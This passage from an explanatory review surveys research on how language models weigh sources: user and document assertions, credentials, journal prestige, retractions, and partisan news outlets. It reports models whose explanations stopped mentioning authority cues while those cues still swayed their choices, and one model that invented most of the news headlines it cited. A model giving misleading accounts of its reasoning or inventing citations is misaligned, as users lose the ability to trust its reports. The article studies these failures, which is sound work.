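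That software compares wording, and it missed all 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. The team therefore added a second test, which checks how many of a report's names, numbers and quotations do not appear in an earlier report. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Neither test helps against separate outlets that agree to publish the same lie.

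### Stored knowledge, the user and the document

Tests that use invented facts can't show how a model weighs its own knowledge against what it is told. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examines this with multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and school mathematics, put to 27 models. Each question appeared in 13 versions, which varied in whether the user, a document, both or neither asserted an answer, and in whether each asserted answer was right.

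The influence of each source was measured as an odds ratio. For the user and the document, the ratio is how many times higher the odds of a correct answer are when that source gives the correct answer. For the model's stored knowledge, it compares the odds on questions the model gets right unaided with the odds on those it gets wrong. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o's ratios were about 70 for its own knowledge, 10.5 for a document and 7.9 for the user. Its own knowledge made up 79% of the sum of the three ratios, and the user's ratio was about three quarters of the document's.

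Documents influenced the model more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this preference. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so the models went from favouring users to favouring documents. The researchers suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources, but training a model not to flatter users could have the same effect.

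When the assertions were detailed and relevant to the question, models gave users and documents almost equal weight. As in Wan's experiment, a text's relevance to the question can matter more than signs of its source.

Most of the models were poor at telling good assertions from bad ones. On average, they accepted a correct answer 78% to 90% of the time when their own was wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time when the user or document asserted a wrong one. A simple score combines these rates:

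discrimination = share of right answers kept + share of corrections accepted − 1

A model that always agrees scores 0, and so does one that never changes its answer. Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode, started at 0.18 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.10. After fine-tuning on all 13 versions of the questions, it reached 0.67 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.32. It distinguished better between right and wrong corrections, but it also rejected about a third of the corrections it needed, up from 8%.

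A model's stored knowledge protects it from some errors better than others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt a source's mistake more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. A model would be more likely to accept a popular myth about vitamins than an arbitrary false figure, even if both came from the same website.

### Whether the answer discloses the conflict

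An assistant doesn't have to pick a winner. It can tell the user that the agency and the podcast disagree, and why. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether models do this. Their method splits an answer into individual claims and uses a language model to check each one against every retrieved document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. The first of their two scores is the share of such claims in the answer. The second averages this ratio over all claims:

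contradiction ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

If an answer includes the claim that large doses of the vitamin prevent colds, and three pages support it while one contradicts it, the claim is in conflict, with a ratio of 0.25 (lower is better). The claim that some people report a benefit but trials found none would have no conflict, because a document counts as support if it backs any part of the claim.

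In one study, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote 100 reports from web pages that disagreed. Just over half of the claims in the reports were in conflict. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives barely helped, lowering GPT-5.4 Mini's share of conflicting claims from 51.3% to 50.4%. Stricter rules, which told the models to attribute information and point out conflicts, raised Qwen3's share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

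The measure may be flawed. Liu's team suspects that it splits a sentence such as "the agency reports no benefit, but the podcast host reports one" into two one-sided claims and counts both as conflicts. If so, it penalises the attribution that readers need. The measure also gives every document equal weight, so an answer that follows nine careful trials and ignores one conspiracy site scores worse than it would if the search had not returned that site.

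Labels that mark where sources conflict are useful as feedback. On a test of common misconceptions, researchers showed models where their sources disagreed and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received general instructions to weigh the evidence. In one failure, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then switched to a wrong answer after counting four documents that it classed as authoritative.

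A model should sometimes resolve a contradiction instead of presenting both sides. In Wan's collection, pages disagreed on whether coral snakes live in Africa because some meant the Old World species and others the American ones. Pages on whether the Florida panther is close to extinction disagreed partly because the population had recovered since the older pages were published. Good answers would distinguish between the two groups of snakes and use the newer figures for the panther.

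*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information, misinformation and no conflict, and scores an answer by whether it handles the case appropriately. It also tests whether a model refuses when the documents can't support any answer. Four open models scored at most 0.43 out of 1 on this, even with a prompt of nearly 2,000 words explaining what to do. After training on fewer than 1,000 examples in which the model first assesses each document and names the type of conflict, all four scored at least 0.83.

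Each document in the training examples also has a quality label based on its web address. A model trained this way may become better at explaining disagreements and also learn to judge pages by where they come from.

### What small models reveal about current assistants

The models Schuster tested have at most 72 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Current assistants reason, search again and write in full sentences. The ranking of institutions above individuals probably carries over to them in some form, because it appeared in models from four developers. The effect of exact repetition is more likely to have shrunk. Metales's team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, accepted 64% of false claims after one report and 76% after three identical ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

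Gemini accepted every false claim when three outlets each phrased it differently. A note that the reports were rewrites of one story lowered the acceptance rate to 36%. When the reports were identical copies, a note that they came from one source lowered the rate to zero, below the 64% for a single report. With that note, Gemini also rejected every true claim, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

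Repeating a false claim makes a model more likely to accept it, even when the model can answer "Unsure". When Metales and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro that option, it accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings. Without that option, it accepted far more after a single report, so forcing a choice mainly exaggerates how much a model believes one source.

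The experiments also used facts that no model could check. The leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted a user's wrong suggestion on trivia questions less than 6% of the time, whereas the older models in Li's study usually accepted such suggestions. A current assistant asked about vitamins and colds can draw on what it learned about the trials and open the agency's page. It has much less evidence to use when someone asks for a minor local official's date of birth and the search returns three short extracts, two with the same wrong year.

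## The effect of credentials, journals and author identity

Suppose the podcast host in the vitamin case brings on a guest whom the transcript introduces as a board-certified physician. She agrees that large doses prevent colds but mentions no trials. She adds a credential to the podcast's side but no new argument. Job titles, famous journals and well-known universities are prestige cues (labels that signal status), and a model may follow them whether or not they add evidence.

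### Endorsements from students and physicians

The hints that Mammen and colleagues added to exam questions isolate the credential, because each hint gave only a person's rank and the answer that person favoured. Across the 11 models, hints from higher ranks generally had more effect, whether they were right or wrong. The clearest case is a small model distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1. Without a hint, it answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. Hints changed its accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

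| Who endorses the answer | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Most of the effect comes at the last step in credentials, from resident to physician. When given a wrong hint from a physician, the model answered 18.7% of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options. The hint also made the model more confident.

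The model does not necessarily trust physicians too much. If a physician is right on a share p of the questions, the expected change in the model's accuracy is 38.1p − 35.6(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above about 48%. Hints from a physician who is right 90% of the time would raise the model's accuracy from 54% to about 85%. Following that physician is a good policy for a model this weak, but a model that gets 95% of the questions right unaided should rarely defer to them.

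The model did worse when the first-year student's hint was right than when it was wrong, as if the student's support counted against an answer. Two of Google's Gemma models showed the same pattern. Wrong hints had raised Qwen-2.5-14B's algebra scores, and they also raised its medical score by 9 to 18 points when they came from the three lower ranks. Only the physician's wrong hint lowered it. The models therefore tend to follow the hierarchy, most reliably at the top, but with many exceptions.

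Mammen and colleagues also looked for expertise inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers prepared correct answers to about 30 questions in each subject, written in styles that ranged from a professor's to a high-school pupil's, without stating who was speaking. In the professor's style, the gene-editing tool CRISPR "enables precise double-stranded breaks in DNA", while the pupil compares it to find-and-replace in a Word document. For each layer, they then calculated:

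steering vector = average activations for professor-style answers − average activations for pupil-style answers

Subtracting this vector while a model answered new questions reduced the influence of a physician's wrong endorsement and moved accuracy back towards the level it had without hints. Adding the vector made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. The method worked best in roughly the middle third of the layers.

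The vector came from writing style alone, and the hints contained only a job title, so these models seem to represent expert prose and expert titles in a similar way. But the two styles also differ in formality and technical vocabulary, which the vector may partly capture. Mammen and colleagues report the effect of subtraction only for wrong endorsements. If subtraction makes a model ignore rank altogether, it would also remove much of the benefit when the physician is right.

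### Human and machine advisers

A model may also receive advice from other AI systems. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that a group of one to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer was right half the time.

When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the tested models followed it 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models gave it. The tested models got about 11% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the other language models had little influence. On moral questions, where the tested models were less accurate without advice, they followed wrong answers from the experts 63.9% of the time and from the language models 38.7% of the time. Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models.

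In a second experiment, the models were shown conflicting answers from one person and one language model. They seldom changed their own answers, but on the reading questions 91% of the changes went towards the person when that person was described as an expert. When the person was described as a friend, only 40% did, and most went towards the language model instead. The models favoured the word "expert" more than the word "human". No AI adviser was described as an expert, so the experiment can't show whether models prefer human experts to equally qualified machines.

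For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also had access to the probabilities behind the answers. On reading questions where the group was wrong, attributing the group's answer to nine experts multiplied the model's odds of choosing it by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. These multipliers would be correct if the advisers were independent and each expert was right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. An accuracy of 71% is a modest estimate for an expert, but independence is doubtful because nine experts who trained in the same field will share some mistakes, and nine language models probably share more.

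Other evidence on human and machine advisers is mixed. In the University of Zurich experiment, most models agreed slightly less with a text when it was labeled as written by an AI. But *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy but then bet on algorithms. They were more likely to pick the stronger adviser when it was an algorithm than when it was a person. The tasks included predicting heart disease, and the models may have learned that algorithms do well at such predictions.

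Expert labels have influenced small open models and several mid-sized commercial ones from 2025. The leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely accepted a user's wrong suggestion on trivia, so expert labels probably have less influence on the strongest current systems when they can answer a question themselves. None of these experiments tested that directly by attaching an expert's name to the suggestion.

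### Journals, authors and universities

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of academic papers' prestige cues on eight more recent models. Each model answered 250 computer science research questions by recommending one of ten papers supplied with each question. The prompt showed each paper's title, abstract, citation count and venue (the journal or conference that published it), along with the authors' universities and h-indices. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

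The researchers then swapped the authority details between high-status and low-status papers, keeping titles and abstracts the same. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B changed 63.2% of its recommendations, Gemini 3 Flash 26.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 24.8% and GPT-5.4 22.4%. The last three are much closer to current systems than the models in most studies of prestige, though they ran without a reasoning step.

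Some of these changes may be noise, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. A changed recommendation also doesn't necessarily favour prestige. The share of recommendations going to each group of papers is better evidence. High-status papers made up 30% of the lists, and their share of recommendations fell from 52.1% to 32.5% after the exchange. Low-status papers made up 20% of the lists, and their share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. The shares would have stayed the same if the models had followed only the titles and abstracts, and the low-status papers would have overtaken the high-status ones if the models had followed only the authority details. Both groups ended up close to their share of the lists, so the authority details and the text seem to have had roughly equal influence.

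Adding prestige to a single paper had much less effect. When the researchers assigned middling papers to elite venues and universities and inflated their citation counts, the models picked them 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance.

To find out which details mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues paired the text of one paper with the details of each of the ten in turn. They scaled the influence of the five details to add up to 1:

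| Detail | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.35 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 |
| Citation count | 0.14 |
| University or company | 0.03 |

The university had little effect once the model had the other details. These weights come from a pilot on three small open models, so their order could differ in commercial models.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that the journal affected scores more than the university did. Four models, the newest of them Claude Haiku 4.5, scored candidates for jobs, grants and loans from 0 to 10. Changing the journal a candidate had published in from a little-known open-access title to *Nature* raised the score by 1.94 points. Changing the university from Guayaquil in Ecuador to MIT raised it by 0.34. The experiment used only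 one pair of journals. The little-known one, which Leyva-Vázquez edits, covers a narrow field, so part of the gap may reflect how relevant the journal's subject was to the post.

An author's university can have little effect on how a model rates a paper when it is the only cue. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini played editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known state universities nearby. The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. They also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant difference. All ten papers had passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and a university's name might matter more for borderline work. The study covers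 one small model from 2024, but Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models on machine-learning papers that also found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions.

Telling a model to ignore prestige can backfire. Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild instruction to judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame, institution, h-index and citations. With it, the three commercial models changed more of their recommendations when the prestige details moved, by 3.9 points on average. The key lines of the instruction don't mention the venue, so the models may have relied on that. A stronger instruction to judge solely by the abstract reduced the rate of changed recommendations across all eight models from 44.2% to 31.4%.

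The same instruction cut the share of explanations that mentioned authority from 31.6% to 7.6%, a much steeper fall. A user who checked the explanations would conclude that the problem had nearly gone. Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and universities before giving the model a paper. This is easier with a model than with human reviewers, who often recognise a colleague's work, but GPT-4o-mini identified who had written six of the ten papers, and the researchers had to reword titles and abstracts to prevent it.

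### When a journal's name is fair evidence

Howell and colleagues call the university effect a bias because the text was identical, so the university carried no information about the paper. That was true in the experiment because the researchers assigned universities at random, but the model couldn't know that. In ordinary use, the university can still be informative when the text is identical. Readers can't tell from a paper whether its authors recorded the data honestly or left out the analyses that failed, and a laboratory's track record bears on both.

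What a journal's name is worth depends on what else the model has read. Suppose 90% of the studies in journal A are well designed and 50% of those in journal B. Suppose also that 75% of well-designed studies hold up in later work and 25% of badly designed ones, whichever journal prints them. A model that has only the journals' names should then expect 70% of A's findings to hold up and 50% of B's:

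- journal A: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70
- journal B: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50

Once the model has read the methods and can tell that a study is well designed, the chance is 75% in either journal, and the journal's name adds no further information. Real journals are more complicated than this example, and how much weight academic work deserves also varies by field. Still, if a search returns only a title and two lines of abstract, the venue is fair evidence of whether a finding is reliable. When the model has the full text, the journal's name should matter only for what the text can't settle, such as honesty and unreported failures.

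By this standard, the recommendation experiment shows a fault, though the 39.2% figure overstates it. The models had to pick the paper that best addressed a question. The abstract mostly shows what a paper is about, and a famous conference doesn't make it more relevant. But "best" could also mean most reliable, in which case some use of the venue would be reasonable. The *Nature* result is harder to call a fault, since the models had no article to read and publication in *Nature* is a real achievement.

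### Nationality and country

Prestigious universities are often in rich countries, so a preference for one can look like a preference for the other. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tried to separate the two by comparing four universities: MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), Framingham State in Massachusetts, and Guayaquil. Prestige raised scores by 0.19 points out of 10, and being in a developed country raised them by 0.13. They conclude that prestige matters more, but the two effects could be equally large. In this design, the gap between the effects equals UNAM's score minus Framingham State's, which was 0.06 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.19).

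Which countries a model favours also depends on the task. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, largely because they favoured poorer countries, while two small open models favoured the Global North. The study tested whom models would help, so it provides little evidence about whose claims they would accept.

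Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a statement's supposed author affects how much models agree with it. The University of Zurich's report of a bias against Chinese authorship is based on this experiment. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics, then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. In the condition with no author, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, with the largest drop, 6.2 points, in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant.

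One pair of ratings suggests how this happens. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". In its reasoning, it wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model had switched from judging the argument to judging whether it suited its author. If anything, a statement deserves more weight when it goes against its author's expected side, as with the business lobby's concession about a tax cut.

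On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's and Mistral's agreement with statements rose by about one point under a Chinese label and fell by one to two points under an American one. The effect of a Chinese label therefore depends on the topic and is not always a penalty. Developers have since replaced all four models, which date from early 2025 or before, so the finding needs repeating before anyone applies it to current assistants.

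### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The journal's name is then no longer evidence for the findings, but copies of the paper still circulate under that name. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of academic papers for training models, and found about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

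Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers were among the retracted papers with the most online attention, and journals had withdrawn all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the training data could have included the retractions. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When a model recognised a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong. The models wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of answers about sound papers.

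The models often replied that nothing in the text indicated a retraction. They seem to have searched the abstract for a notice instead of drawing on stored knowledge, but an abstract from before the retraction can't contain such a notice.

Models do no better when the prompt doesn't ask about retraction. In an earlier study by Thelwall's team, described in *Dead Science Walking* (2026), ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, and none mentioned the retractions or other concerns. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three assistants 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's low figure may reflect difficulty identifying the paper behind each question rather than caution, since ChatGPT was the best of the three at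 identifying them.

An assistant that can search should be able to recognize retracted papers easily, because the information is public. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* looked up 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found 392 marked as retracted. Yet when *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, the best, ChatGPT 5, handled only 8 correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, all made for researchers, didn't produce a fully correct set of answers for any paper. The versions tested date from 2025 at the latest, and an automatic lookup could have improved any of these tools since.

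*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for research assistants:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all papers cited as support)

An assistant that supports its claims with 20 papers, including three retracted ones it doesn't flag, scores 0.85. Retractions are so rare that an assistant with no safeguards could average about 0.998 across all of science. The score is therefore informative only for the disputed or fraud-prone subjects where retractions cluster.

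### False medical claims in clinical form

A document can signal authority without naming an author if it looks like something a hospital would produce. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* measured how often models accepted false medical claims from three kinds of text. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, these were real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation inserted, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

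Language models accepted about 47% of the false claims in discharge notes, 9% of those in Reddit posts and 32% overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Reuters reports that 20 models were tested, while Mount Sinai reports nine. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while others accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims. The models also agreed more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) likewise found that an assertive tone had the strongest effect of the factors it tested, and that authoritative misinformation swayed commercial models more easily than open ones.

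The gap between 47% and 9% probably overstates the effect of format, because the two kinds of text contained different claims. Models train on many texts that debunk popular Reddit myths, but nobody has rebutted a recommendation that researchers invented last year. The rest of each discharge note was also genuine, which gave the models some reason to accept the one false line. A cleaner test would put the same false claim, such as that large doses of a vitamin prevent colds, in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

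## How models rank news outlets and partisan media

When a model ranks one news outlet above another, the ranking may reflect the outlets' quality, their politics or both. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, without any articles, and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. The latest version of the study, from 2025, covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

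On the 3,077 sites that every model scored, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with expert ratings. The models' explanations read like summaries of what others have written about each outlet, so Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, the scores that all nine models gave Reuters, each above 0.9, are far from independent.

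Some of the disagreement with experts comes from factual errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Among models from the same company, smaller ones tended to make more mistakes of this kind, while larger ones more often declined to score unfamiliar sites. But newer models weren't clearly better at rating sites, since the older GPT-3.5's scores also had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts'.

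To look for political bias, Yang and Menczer took 2,683 sites whose audience lean was known from sharing on Twitter. Experts rate the left-leaning sites in this group higher on average, so a raw comparison would mix the models' bias with the experts' opinion. The researchers therefore subtracted one from the other:

rating bias = model's score − experts' score

By this measure, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly more generously than right-leaning ones. The exceptions were GPT-4 and o1-mini. The researchers report the statistical significance of the differences but not their size, and with this many sites even a small difference can be statistically significant.

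Subtracting expert scores from model scores can also show a political bias where there is none. Suppose experts give left-leaning sites an average of 0.7 and right-leaning sites 0.5, and a model doubles every site's distance from 0.6, regardless of its politics. The model's averages are then 0.8 and 0.4, and the differences of +0.1 for the left and −0.1 for the right look like a liberal bias. A model that halved the distances would appear to have a conservative bias. Comparing only sites with the same expert score would avoid this.

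A single sentence in the prompt assigning the model a political identity changed the ranking. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when told they identified as Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when told they identified as Democrats. When told they identified as Independents, five models showed no significant bias and four showed a weaker liberal bias, and these scores were the closest to the experts'. An assistant that adapts to a user's politics could therefore end up favouring the outlets the user already trusts.

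### Choosing between articles

Credibility scores matter most if they affect how a model treats an article. When Khan and colleagues put real outlets' names on made-up stories, models consistently ranked left-leaning and centrist outlets above right-leaning ones.

The standard deviation of the preference percentages shows how strongly a model prefers some outlets to others. If names made no difference, each of the 60 outlets would win about half its comparisons, and the standard deviation would be close to 0. If a model always chose the higher-ranked outlet, the percentages would run evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. When GPT-4.1 Mini was asked directly to rank pairs of outlets, the standard deviation was 29.0, which indicates an almost perfectly strict order. When it chose between articles, the standard deviation was 18.1, which indicates a weaker but still substantial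 preference.

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. Their figures for the article test support this in only some of the model families:

| Larger model | Spread | Smaller model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.1 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 |
| Phi-4 | 19.6 | Phi-4 Mini | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 18.1 | GPT-4.1 Nano | 21.0 |
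| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 10.3 | Ministral 8B | 16.9 |

Very small models probably contain too little information about outlets to have firm preferences, but above a few billion parameters, size seems to matter less than training. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 had a spread of only 4.1, although it started from the same base model as the ordinary version.

In the experiment with real articles from the left, centre and right, the models chose those from the right somewhat less often even when the outlets' names were hidden. Showing the names widened this gap in most of the models, though some smaller ones chose about equally from all three sides. The models chose articles from the right much more often when the researchers swapped the outlet's name for that of a left-leaning or centrist one.

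Part of that last change is defensible, since a conservative account of an event deserves some extra weight when a liberal newspaper publishes it. By the same reasoning, a liberal account published by Fox News deserves some extra weight too. A model that gives extra weight only in the first case is responding to the outlet's standing rather than to the fact that the account goes against the outlet's usual politics.

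Telling the models not to be biased did little, and in some cases it increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. The instruction was to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and consider whether an article was well rounded and backed its claims with evidence.

The researchers also looked for an explanation in ten large public collections of training text, where they counted the documents that mention both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high, so frequency alone doesn't explain the ranking. But the count includes documents that attack an outlet's standards as well as those that praise them, so the models could still have learned the ranking from what people write about the outlets.

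The models' preferences among academic journals were more sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The models also made some poor choices, such as ranking the mathematics and physics journal *Symmetry* above a specialist conference on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics. News preferences changed less with the topic, perhaps because most outlets cover everything. But a business newspaper is a better guide to bond markets than to football, and the models' rankings reflected little of this difference.

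Some preferences depended on how the outlet's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X account name, @apfactcheck. If models rely on how a name is written, a fake outlet could seem more authoritative to them by using a name similar to a real outlet's.

### Citing one side more than the other

An assistant that answers a question doesn't have to pick a single article, since it can cite several. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models a question about a news event from 2024, along with a short passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. There were 1,340 such questions, and each ran with the passages in both orders. In a sample of 50, human judges found the two passages equally relevant 94% of the time. The researchers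 then counted the citations in the answers:

citation preference index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

All five models cited the left-leaning outlets more. The index ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. An index of 10.6% means that 55.3% of citations went to left-leaning outlets and 44.7% to right-leaning ones, a difference of about 24% in the number of citations. An answer that cites both passages once moves the index closer to zero, so the preference was probably stronger in answers that cited only one.

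Removing the outlets' names reduced the index substantially, and swapping them reduced it by about as much again. The names therefore caused most of the preference, though a slight preference for the left-leaning text remained without them. The models had trouble detecting the politics of the text alone, so they could hardly have reacted to it. GPT-4o identified a passage's lean 64% of the time from the text and almost 100% from the outlet's name.

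Six conventional search programs, which rank passages by how well they match the question, had indices between −2.8% and 1.6% on the same material, so the skew in this experiment arose in the language model. It is much smaller than the skew in live search, where Yang found that left-leaning outlets received at least 20 times as many citations as right-leaning ones. A model that cites left-leaning sources 10% to 24% more often can explain only a small part of that gap, unless the skew grows when the model has many pages to choose from.

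Dai and colleagues tried two instructions to correct the preference. One asked for unbiased citations, and the other told the model to analyse each document's possible political bias first. The index rose in nearly all cases. Neither instruction defines an unbiased set of citations, so a model may interpret either one as a request to avoid outlets known for partisanship. If it classifies Breitbart as partisan and the *New York Times* as mainstream, that would raise the index.

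Removing the names works better, but Dai and colleagues don't recommend it because, without the publisher's name, a model can't distinguish a newspaper from a propaganda site.

The preference also appears when models are given no articles. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three models to support or rebut 12 political statements with headlines from a list of ten outlets, four on the left, three in the centre and three on the right. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly named the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and seldom the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* or Fox News. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely named any of the ten.

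Most of the headlines seem to have been invented. A news search found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 headlines. The model had no coverage to consult, so its choice of outlet can't have depended on how well that outlet had covered the subject. To support its answer, it attached the names of outlets that it associated with credible answers.

### Partisan articles in AI browsers

A model can also change the political slant of an article the user has already chosen. Several web browsers now offer to summarise the page on screen. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarise the same 13,777 political articles in February and March 2026. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five from each part of the political spectrum.

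The summaries were about equally accurate across left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In Edge, the source article supported 88.5% of summary sentences for left-leaning outlets, 88.4% for centrist ones and 88.0% for right-leaning ones. The other two browsers were less accurate, but their accuracy also did not differ significantly by political lean.

On average, the summaries were less partisan than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, while 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally, but Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones.

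Attitudes to the parties show a clearer imbalance:

| Article's attitude | Articles | Summary more neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The articles hostile to Republicans outnumber the favourable ones by about 5 to 1. In their summaries, the ratio rises to about 6.6 to 1, excluding the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. For Democrats, the ratio stays a little under 3 to 1. A reader who relies on summaries would see less partisan news overall, but the partisan news that remains would lean further against Republicans.

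Xia and colleagues suggest that the imbalance may come from how articles express their views. An accurate summary of an article that is hostile because it reports a politician's indictment has to keep the indictment, while a short summary of an article that is favourable because of its admiring adjectives will drop them. Some of the imbalance may also be measurement error, since GPT-5.2 did the labelling and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on attitudes to Republicans. Having people label a larger sample of the articles and summaries would help to settle this.

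### How rating bodies score outlets

Most of the preferences described so far run against right-leaning outlets. Models may be politically biased against these outlets, or they may rank them lower because the outlets are less accurate on average. Researchers usually test this by comparing models' ratings with those of organisations that assess news outlets, so their conclusions depend on what those organisations measure.

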